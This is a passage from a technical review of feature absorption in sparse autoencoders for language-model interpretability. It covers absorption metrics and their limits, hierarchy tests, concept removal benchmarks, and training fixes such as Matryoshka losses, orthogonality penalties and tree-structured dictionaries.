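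Other SAEs score much worse. Gupte and colleagues measured 10.0% on Gemma-2-9B but 42.9% on Mistral-7B, averaged over three layers. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* reports 66.1% for a ReLU SAE with an L0 of 285 at layer 8 of Mistral-7B, so a high L0 is evidently not enough to prevent a high score.

### How far to trust the score

Chanin and colleagues called their original measure "a rough estimate of the true absorption rate", and the newer one is also rough because its result depends heavily on the cut-offs. Karvonen and colleagues list a minimum share of 0, a cosine cut-off of −1 and no limit on the number of other latents. With these settings, any latent that overlaps with the probe by chance can count as absorbing.

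A rough calculation shows how large this effect could be. Suppose the main latent supplies 9.5 of the 10 units for "sand", and 80 unrelated latents each fire at 5. In the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B, the typical chance cosine is about 0.017 in size, and half are positive. The positive contributions add up to about 3.3. The score ignores the negative contributions, which cancel the positive ones in the reconstruction. "Sand" would therefore score 3.3/(3.3 + 9.5) = 0.26, even though its main latent works almost perfectly.

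The subspace study allows at most three absorbing latents and requires a cosine of at least 0.1 and a combined share of at least 40%. These limits remove nearly all chance overlaps but also remove real cases, because most of the absorbing latents in the original study had cosines between 0.05 and 0.15. Scores from papers with different settings are not comparable.

Many papers also report the rate of full absorption, the share of tokens on which every main latent is inactive and a single other latent takes over. Each such token scores 1, so the average score should never be lower than this rate. Yet for one TopK SAE on GPT-2, the subspace study reports an average score of 11.6% and a full absorption rate of 22.0%, probably because the study's cosine cut-off for full absorption is only 0.025.

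The two measures can even rank SAEs in opposite orders. Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, studied pruning, which sets some of a model's weights to zero so that it takes fewer resources to run. They compared an SAE trained on the original Gemma-2-2B with one trained on the pruned model, and tested both on the pruned model's residual stream.

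| SAE | Average absorption score | Full absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the original model | 10.6% | 10.2% |
| Trained on the pruned model | 35.5% | 0.1% |

The second SAE's main latents are almost never replaced outright, but they supply too little of the letter's direction. This makes it the better choice when only whether a latent fires matters, but the worse one for work that relies on how strongly it fires. One chart caption in the paper describes higher absorption scores as better, but the paper's tables list raw absorption, where lower is better.

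The alphabet is also a small sample. For the first SAE in the table, the standard deviation across letters was 10.3 percentage points. If the 26 letters were an independent sample of concepts, the standard error would be about 2 points. Small differences between SAEs may therefore depend on which letters are absorbed.

Another problem is that small models spell badly. Karvonen and colleagues saw substantially different patterns on Pythia-160M, which they attribute to weaker representations of the tested concepts. The 2026 pruning study left Pythia-70M out of its absorption results, citing SAEBench's warning that the test is reliable only for models with at least 2 billion parameters.

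### From letters to cities and animals

If first letters were representative of absorption in general, SAEs that score well on letters should also score well on meanings. The subspace study tested this on GPT-2 Small with ten families of concepts, including countries, US cities, months, languages and animals. Each family had 4 to 16 members, and the researchers trained a linear probe to detect any of its members in ordinary text. They then applied the same score as for letters.

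Here are the average absorption scores, in per cent, for SAEs with 24,576 latents:

| SAE | Letters, L0 60 | Letters, L0 120 | Letters, L0 240 | Families, L0 60 | Families, L0 120 | Families, L0 240 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 11.6 | 21.7 | 23.1 | 49.2 | 52.7 | 54.3 |
| BatchTopK | 9.1 | 25.3 | 32.4 | 48.8 | 55.2 | 65.9 |
| Matryoshka | 17.9 | 37.5 | 52.1 | 32.0 | 46.4 | 59.4 |

Absorption was higher for families than for letters in every row, which is evidence against the idea that spelling is unusually prone to absorption. Matryoshka SAEs were the worst of the three on letters at every L0, but the best on families at an L0 of 60 or 120. A first-letter score from GPT-2 is therefore a poor guide to which SAE will have the best latent for "country". The study gives only averages over the ten families, so it doesn't show whether absorption differs between, for example, cities and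 animals. Some scores are also very noisy. For TopK at an L0 of 120, the standard deviation across three training runs was 18 points.

Scores in the table rise with L0, but on Gemma they fell, as the simple theory predicts. GPT-2's poor spelling might distort the results for letters, but it can't explain the same trend for families. The rise may be partly because the score doesn't depend on why other latents carry the probe's direction. An SAE with 240 active latents may simply spread "country" across many of them. As with absorption, the user would then have no single latent that is a good detector, but the remedy could be different. For BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs, full absorption of letters also rose with L0, so the extra spread was not limited to latents that fired too weakly.

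Absorption can also be tested without probes, by comparing pairs of latents directly. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) does this for SAEs trained on images. One of its measures is the probability that the parent's latent fires when the child's does. If a "tennis racket" latent fires on 100 images and the "tennis" latent fires on 30 of those, the score is 0.3. Another measure is the rank correlation between the strength of the parent's latent and that of its most active child, on inputs where at least one child is active. It detects a softer form of absorption, in which the parent weakens as the child gets stronger but never switches off.

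Grandien and colleagues conclude that both forms systematically damage the hierarchies in current SAEs, so absorption is not limited to spelling, or even to language. However, their measures require a list of parent-child pairs, which researchers sometimes build from how often latents fire together. A fully absorbed pair never fires together, so a list built this way could leave out the worst cases.

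### Specific latents that contain general ones

The theory also predicts that the decoder direction of a specific latent contains the directions of more general concepts. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues found independent evidence of this, without using labels or probes, in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025). They trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of a first one. The meta-SAE reconstructs each direction from a few "meta-latents". The direction of a latent for Einstein broke down into meta-latents for "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others.

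Leask and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared SAEs of different sizes. They inserted latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one trained on the same layer of GPT-2 Small or Gemma-2-2B. Some latents improved the reconstruction, so they carried information that the smaller SAE had missed. Others made it worse, because the smaller SAE already represented the same information, which was then added twice. Some of these redundant latents closely resembled several latents in the smaller SAE, as if the larger SAE had merged them. Meta-latents also resembled the latents of smaller SAEs.

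The meta-SAE result supports only half of the account of absorption. It shows that the "Einstein" latent's decoder direction includes a "scientist" component, but not that the "scientist" latent fails to fire on Einstein. Merging independent features would produce the same decoder columns, and "Germany" is not strictly a parent of "Einstein". The meta-SAE is also a sparse autoencoder, so the components it finds are subject to the same pressures as the latents it decomposes.

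Zhang provides some causal evidence from Pythia-160m. Adding the direction of a WordNet family to the residual stream made words for the parent category more likely, and subtracting it made them less likely. Adding the direction of one of the family's children raised the parent category by the same median amount. Steering with a specific direction is therefore likely to push the general concept too. But a child's direction may contain its parent's in the model itself, as the geometry of Park and colleagues implies, so the result doesn't show that an SAE caused the overlap.

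### Removing a concept

Karvonen and colleagues argue that deleting a concept is a harder test of an SAE than steering with it. A few strong latents may be enough to steer a model, but deleting a concept requires finding every latent that carries it, so an absorbed concept should be especially hard to delete.

One of their tests, spurious correlation removal (SCR), starts with a classifier trained only on male professors and female nurses, which learns to use gender as well as profession. The researchers set the latents most relevant to gender to zero and test the classifier on a balanced set of people. The score is

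(accuracy after − accuracy before) / (best accuracy − accuracy before)

where the best accuracy comes from a classifier trained on profession alone. If accuracy rises from 60% to 74% and the best is 95%, the score is 14/35 = 0.4. If the general gender latents have lost "actress" and "waitress" to latents for those words, removing the general latents leaves some gender information behind.

In most designs, SCR scores fell as the SAE got wider, and absorption also got worse. Karvonen and colleagues checked that the scores fell not only because they were deleting a smaller fraction of a larger SAE. They suggest that splitting or absorption may be responsible, but did not test either cause separately. Matryoshka SAEs did well on both absorption and SCR, but they differ from the other designs in more than absorption, so their results don't show whether absorption lowers SCR scores.

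The 2026 pruning study shows that deletion can fail for other reasons. Gupte and colleagues kept each SAE fixed and removed the smaller half of the model's weights. They also measured targeted probe perturbation (TPP), which tests whether deleting one concept's latents leaves other concepts alone. These are the averages over all layers of Gemma-2-2B:

| Measure | Original model | Pruned model |
|---|---|---|
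| Absorption (lower is better) | 8.4% | 8.0% |
| SCR (higher is better) | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| TPP (higher is better) | 0.045 | 0.013 |

Absorption hardly changed, while SCR fell by about a third and TPP by about 70%. A low absorption score therefore does not guarantee that an SAE is useful for editing a model, and not every failed edit is due to absorption.

### Detection and steering against simpler methods

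SAEs often don't outperform other tools, which makes absorption matter more. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that baseline methods beat SAEs on several SAEBench tasks. Three other studies from 2025 reached similar conclusions.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni and colleagues compared classifiers built on SAE latents with classifiers built on ordinary activations, across 113 datasets. They chose conditions where readable latents might help, such as scarce data, noisy labels, unbalanced classes and test data that differed from the training data. The SAE classifiers did better on some datasets, but adding SAE latents to a set of standard methods did not consistently improve results.

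*AxBench*, by Wu and colleagues, tested concept detection and steering on Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Prompting steered the models best, followed by finetuning. A simple method, which uses the difference between the average activations with and without a concept, did very well at detection. SAEs were not competitive at either task.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team then reported negative results from an attempt to detect harmful intent in users' prompts. Linear probes generalised better to new kinds of prompt than classifiers built on a few SAE latents did. The team decided to give SAE research a lower priority.

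None of these comparisons isolates absorption as the cause. Absorption can explain why a single latent makes a poor detector, but it is a weaker explanation when a classifier can use many latents. If the training data includes dogs, such a classifier can recover them by adding the "dog" latent to the "animal" latent. It would still miss zebras if a "zebra" latent had absorbed "animal" and the training data included no zebras. Absorption should therefore make SAE classifiers do especially badly on new kinds of example, which is what Google DeepMind found. But the SAEs may also have lacked latents for some aspects of harmful intent, lost information in reconstruction or mixed features through hedging, any of which could produce the same result.

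A more direct test would use the examples that a probe catches and the SAE classifier misses. If absorption is the cause, specific latents should carry the probe's direction on those examples, and adding these latents to the classifier should recover the missed examples. If the SAE's reconstruction lacks the direction, no choice of latents will help.

Absorption distorts the child's decoder but not the parent's. In steering, it therefore seems a poor explanation for bad results with general latents and a better one for side effects with specific latents.

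### Circuit analysis

Researchers also use latents to trace circuits, the chains of steps by which a model turns an input into an output. Absorption can make one general step look like many specific ones.

Suppose a model uses the same "starts with S" direction to name the first letter of 1,000 words. An SAE's general "starts with S" latent fires on 700 of them, and word-specific latents have absorbed the feature for the other 300. The circuit for "sand" would run from the general latent to the answer, while the circuit for "short" would start from the "short" latent. Someone who studied only the circuit for "short" would probably conclude that the model had memorised the word's first letter, but the ablations in the first-letter study make that unlikely.

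Averaging over many prompts makes the absorbing latents easy to miss. The general latent matters on 70% of the prompts, while each absorbing latent matters on only one in 1,000. If the researcher keeps only latents with a large average effect, the circuit will contain just the general latent and fail on the 300 words whose absorbing latents were dropped. Lowering the cut-off to include them would add 300 latents to the diagram for a single step. The researcher could group the latents by their shared direction, but that requires already knowing the direction.

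Training creates a similar incentive for absorption in transcoders, a variant of SAEs that researchers use to simplify circuit analysis. A transcoder takes the input of one of the model's layers and predicts the layer's output from a few active latents. The two-feature argument applies if the layer writes one vector for "animal" and another for "dog", and the encoder can distinguish dogs from other animals. The argument doesn't show how much absorption trained transcoders have. Measuring that would require a test such as the first-letter score, adapted to a layer's output.

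A crosscoder is a single dictionary trained on two versions of a model, such as before and after finetuning, to find out what changed. Each latent has a separate decoder direction for each version. Suppose finetuning makes the "animal" direction twice as strong and changes nothing else. Without absorption, the change would appear in the decoder of one "animal" latent, but absorption would make it also appear in the decoders for "dog", "cat" and every other child that carries the parent's direction. One general change could then easily look like dozens of unrelated ones.

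## Changing the training objective: Matryoshka autoencoders and added penalties

In the two-feature proof, absorption doesn't worsen the reconstruction, because the child's latent supplies whatever the parent's latent leaves out. If this explanation is right, a training loss that rises when the parent's latent fails to fire should produce less absorption. Researchers have tried several such losses, mainly to get better dictionaries, but the results also test the explanation.

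### The Matryoshka loss

Bussmann and colleagues named the Matryoshka SAE after Russian nesting dolls. It keeps its latents in a fixed order and divides them into nested groups. The first group might be the first 2,048 latents, the second the first 6,144 (including the first group), and so on up to the whole SAE. Each group has to reconstruct the activation using only its own latents, and the loss adds up the errors:

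L = ‖a − â₁‖² + ‖a − â₂‖² + … + ‖a − âₙ‖²

Here âᵢ is the decoder bias plus the contributions of the latents in group i. Versions with an L1 penalty also add the penalty for each group. After training, researchers normally use all the latents together, as with any other SAE.

Suppose the first group contains the "animal" latent from the two-feature proof but not the "dog" latent. On a dog, the input is f₁ + f₂. Without absorption, the first group outputs f₁ and misses f₂, so its squared error is 1. With full absorption, the "animal" latent is off, so the first group outputs zero and its squared error is 2. The second group contains both latents and reconstructs the dog perfectly either way, so full absorption adds 1 to the total reconstruction error. If decoder columns have length 1, full absorption also reduces the L1 penalty over the two groups by 1.59λ, so it raises the total loss for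 any λ below about 0.63.

With partial absorption, the first group's error is 1 + δ². The table shows the loss on a dog for λ = 0.1.

| δ | Ordinary SAE | First group | Matryoshka SAE (both groups) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | 1.100 | 1.300 |
| 0.1 | 0.190 | 1.100 | 1.290 |
| 0.5 | 0.162 | 1.300 | 1.462 |
| 1 | 0.141 | 2.000 | 2.141 |

In the ordinary SAE, the loss keeps falling as δ increases, until absorption is complete. In the Matryoshka SAE, the loss is lowest near δ = 0.1. The added error grows with δ² while the reduction in the L1 penalty grows with δ, so a small enough amount of absorption always lowers the loss. At this minimum, the "animal" latent would fire at about 0.90 on dogs. On other animals it would fire at 0.95 rather than 1, because an L1 penalty shrinks every activation a little.

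Most Matryoshka SAEs for language models use BatchTopK, which has no L1 penalty. Absorption helps these SAEs by freeing a slot for another latent. Suppose the input also contains an unrelated feature f₃ at strength 0.8, whose latent is in the second group, and the SAE has only two slots. The two kinds of SAE then have these squared errors:

| | Ordinary SAE | Matryoshka SAE (both groups) |
|---|---|---|
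| No absorption, f₃ dropped | 0.64 | 1.64 + 0.64 = 2.28 |
| Full absorption, f₃ kept | 0 | 2.64 + 0 = 2.64 |

When the parent's latent doesn't fire, the slot it frees normally goes to a latent that was too weak to get one before. That latent removes less error than the parent's absence adds to the first group. Each additional group that contains the parent's latent but not the child's adds the same error again.

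### From toy trees to Gemma

Bussmann and colleagues first tested the design on the artificial tree of features, where a standard SAE's parent latents had stopped firing when a child feature was present. They gave both SAEs 20 latents, one per feature, and drew ten group sizes at random for each batch when training the Matryoshka SAE. The Matryoshka SAE's parent latents fired whether or not a child feature was present, and its decoder directions matched the true features, apart from small overlaps.

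They then looked at a four-layer language model trained on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories. An SAE with 300 latents had one for female words, such as "she", "girl", "Lily" and "Sue". In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the matching latent did not activate on "Lily" and "Sue", which had latents of their own. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents and the same average sparsity also had latents for both names, but its general latent for female names still activated on them. This is one chosen example, but it shows that a dictionary with far more than 1,000 latents can contain both the general latent and the specific ones.

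The main test used the residual stream at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Bussmann and colleagues trained Matryoshka SAEs with 65,536 latents in five groups on 500 million tokens. They compared these with six other designs trained on the same data in the same order. Here is the comparison with BatchTopK at an L0 of 40:

| Measure | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| First-letter absorption | 0.49 | 0.05 |
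| Latents needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

Absorption fell by about 90%, and explained variance fell by two percentage points. We would expect some loss, because absorption saves latents, so an SAE with less absorption has fewer left for everything else at the same L0. The language model's predictions were affected less than the reconstruction. When the model ran on reconstructed activations, its predictions were about as good with the Matryoshka SAEs as with the others at higher L0 values. Training took about 50% longer.

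Matryoshka SAEs also did better outside spelling tasks, clearly beating the other designs on SCR and TPP, the two tests of removing a concept. Bussmann and colleagues then picked the single most relevant latent for each of 35 classification tasks, covering professions, sentiment, languages, code and news. Matryoshka latents were more accurate than BatchTopK latents at every L0, and more accurate than those of every other design at low L0.

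The decoder directions of Matryoshka SAEs also had less in common. When Bussmann and colleagues trained meta-SAEs on the decoder directions of SAEs with 36,864 latents, the meta-SAEs explained 55% of the variance for BatchTopK and 42% for Matryoshka. This fits the prediction that a child's decoder direction contains less of its parent's when the parent latent keeps firing, but less merging of independent features would also lower the figure.

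The large improvement on Gemma-2-2B doesn't establish that the nested loss reduces absorption in every model. On GPT-2, as described earlier, Matryoshka SAEs had the most first-letter absorption of three designs. On small models trained only to play chess or Othello, where researchers know which board features to look for, they did about as well as other designs at low L0 and slightly worse at high L0.

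### Hedging in the early groups

The early groups of a Matryoshka SAE are in effect narrow SAEs, so they hedge. In the example above, the first group would mix some of "dog" into the "animal" latent. Chanin and colleagues argue that the Matryoshka loss therefore increases hedging while reducing absorption.

The mixing can also spread to the children's latents. Suppose the parent's decoder is f₁ + h(f₂ + f₃), where f₂ is "dog", f₃ is "cat" and h is a small number. On every dog, the parent's latent wrongly adds hf₃. To cancel this, the "dog" latent has to add (1 − h)f₂ − hf₃, which includes a negative amount of "cat". This kind of hedging could explain the small overlaps in the toy tree.

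Because hedging and absorption distort the parent's encoder in opposite directions, Chanin and colleagues tried to make them cancel by giving the groups different weights:

L = β₁‖a − â₁‖² + β₂‖a − â₂‖² + … + βₙ‖a − âₙ‖²

The loss is the usual Matryoshka loss when every weight is 1, and the loss of an ordinary SAE when every weight except the last is 0.

They tested this on the data with one parent and three equally common children, using a first group that contained only the parent's latent. All the SAEs started from the correct solution. With a first-group weight of 0, training produced absorption. When they stopped the full SAE's loss from influencing the first group, which is equivalent to an infinite weight, the parent's encoder gained positive amounts of all three children. With a weight of 0.25, the SAE stayed almost exactly at the correct solution.

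A single weight can't balance children that occur at different rates. Chanin and colleagues repeated the experiment with children present in 2%, 20% and 50% of the inputs that contain the parent. The best weight was about 0.17, which left slight absorption of the rarest child and slight hedging of the most common one. They suggested learning a separate weight for each latent but did not try it.

For Gemma-2-2B, Chanin and colleagues trained SAEs with 32,768 latents in five groups and made each group's weight a fixed multiple of the next group's. They trained ten SAEs for each multiple. A multiple of about 0.75, which gives weights of 0.32, 0.42, 0.56, 0.75 and 1, did better than both the ordinary SAE and the usual Matryoshka SAE on TPP, feature splitting and sparse probing, and absorption remained low. SCR scores, however, kept improving at higher multiples. SCR and TPP are supposed to measure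 much the same thing, and Chanin and colleagues could not explain the disagreement. Better-balanced latents may be better classifiers, but it's less clear that they are better for removing a concept.

An experiment by Bussmann and colleagues seems to contradict this result. They weighted each group by the number of latents it added, and both absorption and SCR got worse. This is probably because their weighting reduced the influence of the early groups much more. If they used their standard five groups, the first group's weight was only about a seventeenth of the last group's, compared with a third in the balanced SAE. Reducing the early weights slightly may correct hedging, but the SAE becomes close to an ordinary one again if they are reduced a lot.

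### Turning the effect up and down

That experiment was one of several in which Bussmann and colleagues varied how strongly the loss protects early latents. They trained these SAEs on 200 million tokens and compared them with the standard version, which has five equally weighted groups.

| Change | Absorption | Other effects |
|---|---|---|
| Early groups count for less | Worse | Predictions as good as with BatchTopK, worse SCR |
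| Three groups | Worse | Better predictions, worse SCR |
| Ten groups | Slightly better | Much worse predictions and interpretability scores |
| Later groups can't influence earlier latents | Better at low L0 | Worse predictions, sparse probing and SCR |

"Predictions" here means the language model's next-token loss when it runs on the reconstructed activations.

Absorption rises when the protection is weaker and falls when it is stronger. This is better evidence about the cause than a single comparison between two designs, which could differ for some unrelated reason. The last row also matches the toy experiment in which the first group had an infinite weight. The toy SAE had no absorption but a lot of hedging, which could be why the language-model version did worse on probing and SCR. Minimising the absorption score alone would therefore lead to the wrong design.

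### Penalising similar decoder directions

Another approach targets the child's decoder by penalizing similar columns, as Demian Till proposed. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) tested such a penalty on a large scale in *OrtSAE*.

For each latent, their penalty finds the most similar other decoder column and squares the cosine between the two. It then averages these squares over all latents:

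L_orth = average over i of (max over j ≠ i of cos(dᵢ, dⱼ))²

Comparing every pair of 65,536 latents at each training step would take too long, so Korznikov and colleagues randomly divided the latents into eight blocks each time and compared only those in the same block. A given parent and child were therefore compared in about one step in eight. The researchers added the penalty, with a coefficient of 0.25, to a BatchTopK SAE and trained it on 500 million tokens at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B.

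At an L0 of 70, absorption was 65% lower and composition 15% lower than in traditional SAEs, while SCR improved by 6%. The SAE explained slightly less variance than BatchTopK but about 2% more than a Matryoshka SAE. The average cosine between a latent and its nearest neighbour was 2.7 times lower than with BatchTopK, and close to the value for random columns.

The size of the reduction is good evidence for the account of absorption. The penalty affects only the decoder and has no term for the parent's latent failing to fire, yet the gaps in the general latents shrank. We would have no reason to expect this if those gaps had nothing to do with the parent's direction inside the child's decoder.

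The penalty doesn't completely rule out absorption, though. As with the Matryoshka loss, the amount it adds to the loss grows with δ² when δ is small, so slight absorption can still lower the total. Two latents with perpendicular directions also avoid the penalty, even if the parent's latent misses the child, as in the 45° rotation of a tied SAE.

A more basic worry, which Till recognised, is that some features may really have similar directions. If "dog" and "wolf" have similar directions at layer 12, a penalty that pushes their latents apart makes the dictionary less accurate. Near-random similarity between columns is a sign that the penalty works, but a correct dictionary may not have it.

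*C²R* (2026) addresses the related concern that a uniform penalty can destroy latents for rare features early in training. It penalizes the latents' activations, so the strength of the correction depends on how strongly they fire. It uses the similarity of their decoder columns only to decide which latents are redundant. Combining this penalty with OrtSAE's gave further improvements, so the two penalties' effects don't fully overlap.

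The argument behind C²R holds only if the general latent accounts for far more total squared activation than the part another latent has taken over. In the absorption pairs the study examined, the median ratio was about 82 to 1, and 88% of pairs met the exact condition. The remaining pairs mostly had very little absorption. General latents with gaps therefore still provide most of the representation of their concept, which makes the gaps easy to overlook.

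### Reusing a fixed set of general latents

In *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Martin-Linares and Ling (2025) tried to find general latents that remain useful when an SAE is retrained. They started with a public Matryoshka SAE for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and repeated the following steps.

1. Estimate how much each latent in the smallest group affects the language model's next-token loss, by multiplying its activation by the gradient of the loss along its decoder direction.
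2. Keep the smallest set of latents that accounts for 90% of the total effect. This set is the core.
3. Train a new SAE in which the core latents have the same encoder directions as before, and freeze those directions. Everything else starts again from random values.

The process ran for seven rounds, and 197 latents made it into the core in both of the last two. Martin-Linares and Ling then trained new SAEs around these latents at several sparsity levels. The new SAEs had as little absorption as an ordinary Matryoshka SAE, or less, but their automated interpretability scores dropped sharply at the lowest L0 values.

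The frozen encoder directions should discourage absorption, because absorption requires the parent's encoder to gain a negative component along the child's direction. The main version also exempts the core latents from the sparsity limit, which should help because an inactive core latent then doesn't free a slot for another latent. This exemption is probably not the main reason for the low absorption, though, since Martin-Linares and Ling found similar trends in a version where the core latents counted toward the limit.

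Freezing an encoder also preserves its faults, so if a latent in the original SAE had gaps or had mixed in parts of its children, every later SAE will have the same problem. The biases and decoders can still change, so the same direction may fire more or less often in a new SAE. As a control, Martin-Linares and Ling trained an SAE around 197 random directions, and it gradually stopped using them. The selected directions are evidently useful for reconstruction, but this doesn't show that each one is a clean general concept.

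Finding the core also takes several full training runs. The evidence is weaker than for the nested loss because it comes from one layer of one model and because the new SAEs already use a Matryoshka loss, which accounts for much of their low absorption.

### Use in Gemma Scope 2

The SAEs in which researchers first measured absorption came from Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope. Its successor, Gemma Scope 2, was publicly announced on 19 December 2025 (Google DeepMind, 2025). It covers every layer of the Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, with SAEs of up to a million latents. Google DeepMind trained it with a version of the Matryoshka loss because, according to *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, that loss "has been documented to help reduce" absorption.

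The adoption shows that a major developer of SAEs found the earlier results convincing enough to accept the method's drawbacks, but it doesn't add a new measurement of absorption. *Gemma Scope 2 Technical Paper* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) evaluates only reconstruction, firing rates and interpretability. It lists whether Matryoshka SAEs help to resolve feature splitting as an open problem. It also reports that the loss orders the latents roughly as intended, with early latents firing considerably more often than later ones, though not in strict order of frequency.

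Gemma Scope 2's training also penalises latents that fire very often. This is useful because such latents are often hard to interpret, but it may work against the Matryoshka loss. McDougall and colleagues report that an aggressive version of the penalty can eliminate all latents that fire on more than 10% of tokens. If a concept is present on 20% of tokens, a latent that fires on at most 10% must miss at least half of them. The parent's latent might then fail to fire where some of its children's latents do, as in absorption, or split into several latents. An absorption test on Gemma Scope 2 would show whether this happens.

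### How far the reductions identify the cause

The designs interfere with absorption at different points. The nested loss increases when the parent's latent fails to fire, the similarity penalty increases when the child's decoder contains the parent, and freezing prevents the parent's encoder from gaining a negative amount of the child. Chanin and colleagues had found these same encoder and decoder changes in the toy models. The interventions probably lowered absorption scores because they target these changes.

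The Matryoshka SAEs learn general first-letter latents that cover nearly all matching words, with the same kind of encoder and at the same L0. This also weakens two alternative explanations for absorption. If Gemma-2-2B had no first-letter direction for words like "short", such latents would be hard to learn under any loss. If a linear encoder could not separate the general concept from everything else, changing the loss would not help.

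These designs all keep the pressure for sparsity and add a loss term that discourages absorption. They therefore show that absorption depends on the balance between these parts of the loss, while the evidence that sparsity encourages absorption comes from experiments that vary the L1 coefficient or L0. In language models, the nested loss might also help by guiding training to the general latents first and so avoiding the bad solutions described by Tang and colleagues. That explanation doesn't apply to the balanced toy SAE, which started at the correct solution and stayed there, while the SAE with an ordinary loss moved away.

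### Where absorption can survive

The nested loss protects a parent from absorption only if some group contains the parent's latent without the child's. If both latents are added in the same group, every reconstruction that includes one includes the other, and the loss is the same for the pair as in an ordinary SAE. In the Gemma SAEs of Bussmann and colleagues, the last group adds 34,816 latents, more than half of the total, so any parent and child that are both among them are unprotected.

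The fall from 0.49 to 0.05 was measured on first letters, which are close to a best case for the design. "Starts with S" applies to a large share of all words, so its latent is likely to be in the first group, while latents for most individual words are not. A concept such as deception is much rarer in ordinary text, so its general latent might be in the last group, together with the latents for particular kinds of deception. A low first-letter score would not reveal the resulting gaps in the general latent.

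The order can also go wrong when a child is much stronger than its parent. In the SAE with the "short" latent, the word's own part was about 8.3 times as strong as the "starts with S" part. At those strengths, a latent for the word removes about 8.3² + 1 = 70 units of squared error each time it fires, compared with 1 for the letter's latent. If a word makes up more than about 1.4% of the tokens starting with S, its latent would therefore reduce the first group's total error more than the letter's latent would. With 2,048 latents, the first group has room for both, but the word's latent can then absorb the letter because they are in the same group.

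Adding more groups would separate more pairs, and the version with ten groups had slightly less absorption. But its first group was much smaller, with only 384 latents if the dictionary was scaled to 65,536, and narrower groups have more hedging.

A low absorption score can also be partly due to hedging. Suppose the "animal" latent gains a positive amount of "dog" from hedging in its early group and a negative amount from absorption. If the two cancel, the latent fires at the right strength on dogs and works for detecting animals. But the cancellation depends on how often each child appears, so it can fail for rare children, as it did in the toy experiment with unequal rates. The latent may then be weak on those children even if it works well on average.

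## Autoencoders with a built-in hierarchy

A Matryoshka SAE encourages general latents to come first, but its dictionary is still a flat list. It doesn't record that "dog" belongs under "animal", so anyone who wants the hierarchy has to infer it afterwards. Several other designs build the hierarchy into the autoencoder.

A chain of three concepts is enough to compare them. Let f₁, f₂ and f₃ be perpendicular vectors of length 1 for "animal", "dog" and "labrador", so that the activation for a labrador is f₁ + f₂ + f₃. An ordinary SAE with full absorption reconstructs this activation with a single "labrador" latent, while its "animal" and "dog" latents stay off.

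### A rule from image processing

Hierarchical dictionaries are older than SAEs for language models. *Proximal Methods for Hierarchical Sparse Coding* (Jenatton, Mairal and colleagues, 2010) arranged dictionaries for images and documents in a tree. An element may be active only if all its ancestors are, so "labrador" requires "dog", and "dog" requires "animal".

They encourage this with a penalty. Each element forms a group with all its descendants, and the penalty adds up the sizes of the groups:

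Ω(z) = ‖(z_animal, z_dog, z_labrador)‖ + ‖(z_dog, z_labrador)‖ + |z_labrador|

The size of a group can be its Euclidean length or its largest entry. Penalizing this size tends to set whole groups to zero, so when "dog" is set to zero, "labrador" is too.

The tree penalty can reverse the incentive for absorption. With decoder columns of length 1, three separate latents each fire at 1 on a labrador, while a fully absorbed "labrador" latent fires alone at √3. Absorption therefore lowers an L1 penalty from 3 to 1.73, but it raises the tree penalty (using each group's largest entry) from 3 to 5.20, because the "labrador" activation counts in all three groups. However, a little absorption still lowers the tree penalty if the "labrador" part is weaker than the "dog" part.

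Jenatton and colleagues chose the shape of the tree in advance and let training determine its content. They saw it as an advantage that the elements would "*self-organize* to match the prior". The tree penalty clearly helped in image denoising, where the tree suits the data well. With one standard set of image components and moderate noise, it left roughly a fifth less squared error than L1 did. They also warned that forcing activations to be non-negative, as SAEs do, can break the tree's rule by setting a parent to zero while its child stays active.

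### Small SAEs inside a larger one

Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, started from the finding of Park and colleagues that a child's vector is its parent's vector plus a step. Their SAE represents the parent and the step separately:

1. A TopK SAE selects 32 top-level latents, such as "dog".
2. Each selected latent passes the activation to a small SAE of its own, which works in only 4 or 8 dimensions.
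3. The small SAE has 16 or 64 sublatents, such as "labrador" and "poodle", and keeps only the strongest.
4. The output is the sum of the top-level latents' contributions and their sublatents' contributions.

An extra loss term asks the top-level latents to reconstruct the activation alone, so that they don't become mere switches for the small SAEs.

When the input mentions a labrador, the "dog" latent would write f₂ and its "labrador" sublatent would write f₃. Absorbing "dog" into the sublatent gains nothing, because every active top-level latent comes with a sublatent that doesn't count toward the limit on active latents, and switching "dog" off would switch "labrador" off too. But the design has only two levels, so "animal" and "dog" would both be top-level latents, and "dog" could absorb "animal" just as in an ordinary TopK SAE.

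Muchane and colleagues trained the design on a billion activations from layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, using Wikipedia articles in many languages. It reconstructed activations much better than TopK SAEs with the same number of top-level latents. That comparison favours the new design, which can use up to 32 sublatents in addition to its 32 top-level latents, but it needed nearly the same amount of compute because the small SAEs run only when needed.

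First-letter absorption was lower than in the TopK SAEs and grew more slowly with width. This is a little surprising, because a "starts with S" latent can have at most 64 sublatents, and far more than 64 words begin with S. Part of the improvement must therefore come from something other than the sublatents, perhaps the extra loss term, which resembles a Matryoshka loss with two groups.

Muchane and colleagues judged interpretability mainly from examples, because they consider general automated scores misleading for abstract latents. They also compared the eight strongest latents at the end of the same text in different languages. Between English and French, the two sets differed by an average of 8.4 latents in the new design and 9.8 in the TopK SAEs (16 would mean no overlap). The new design therefore duplicated general concepts across languages somewhat less often.

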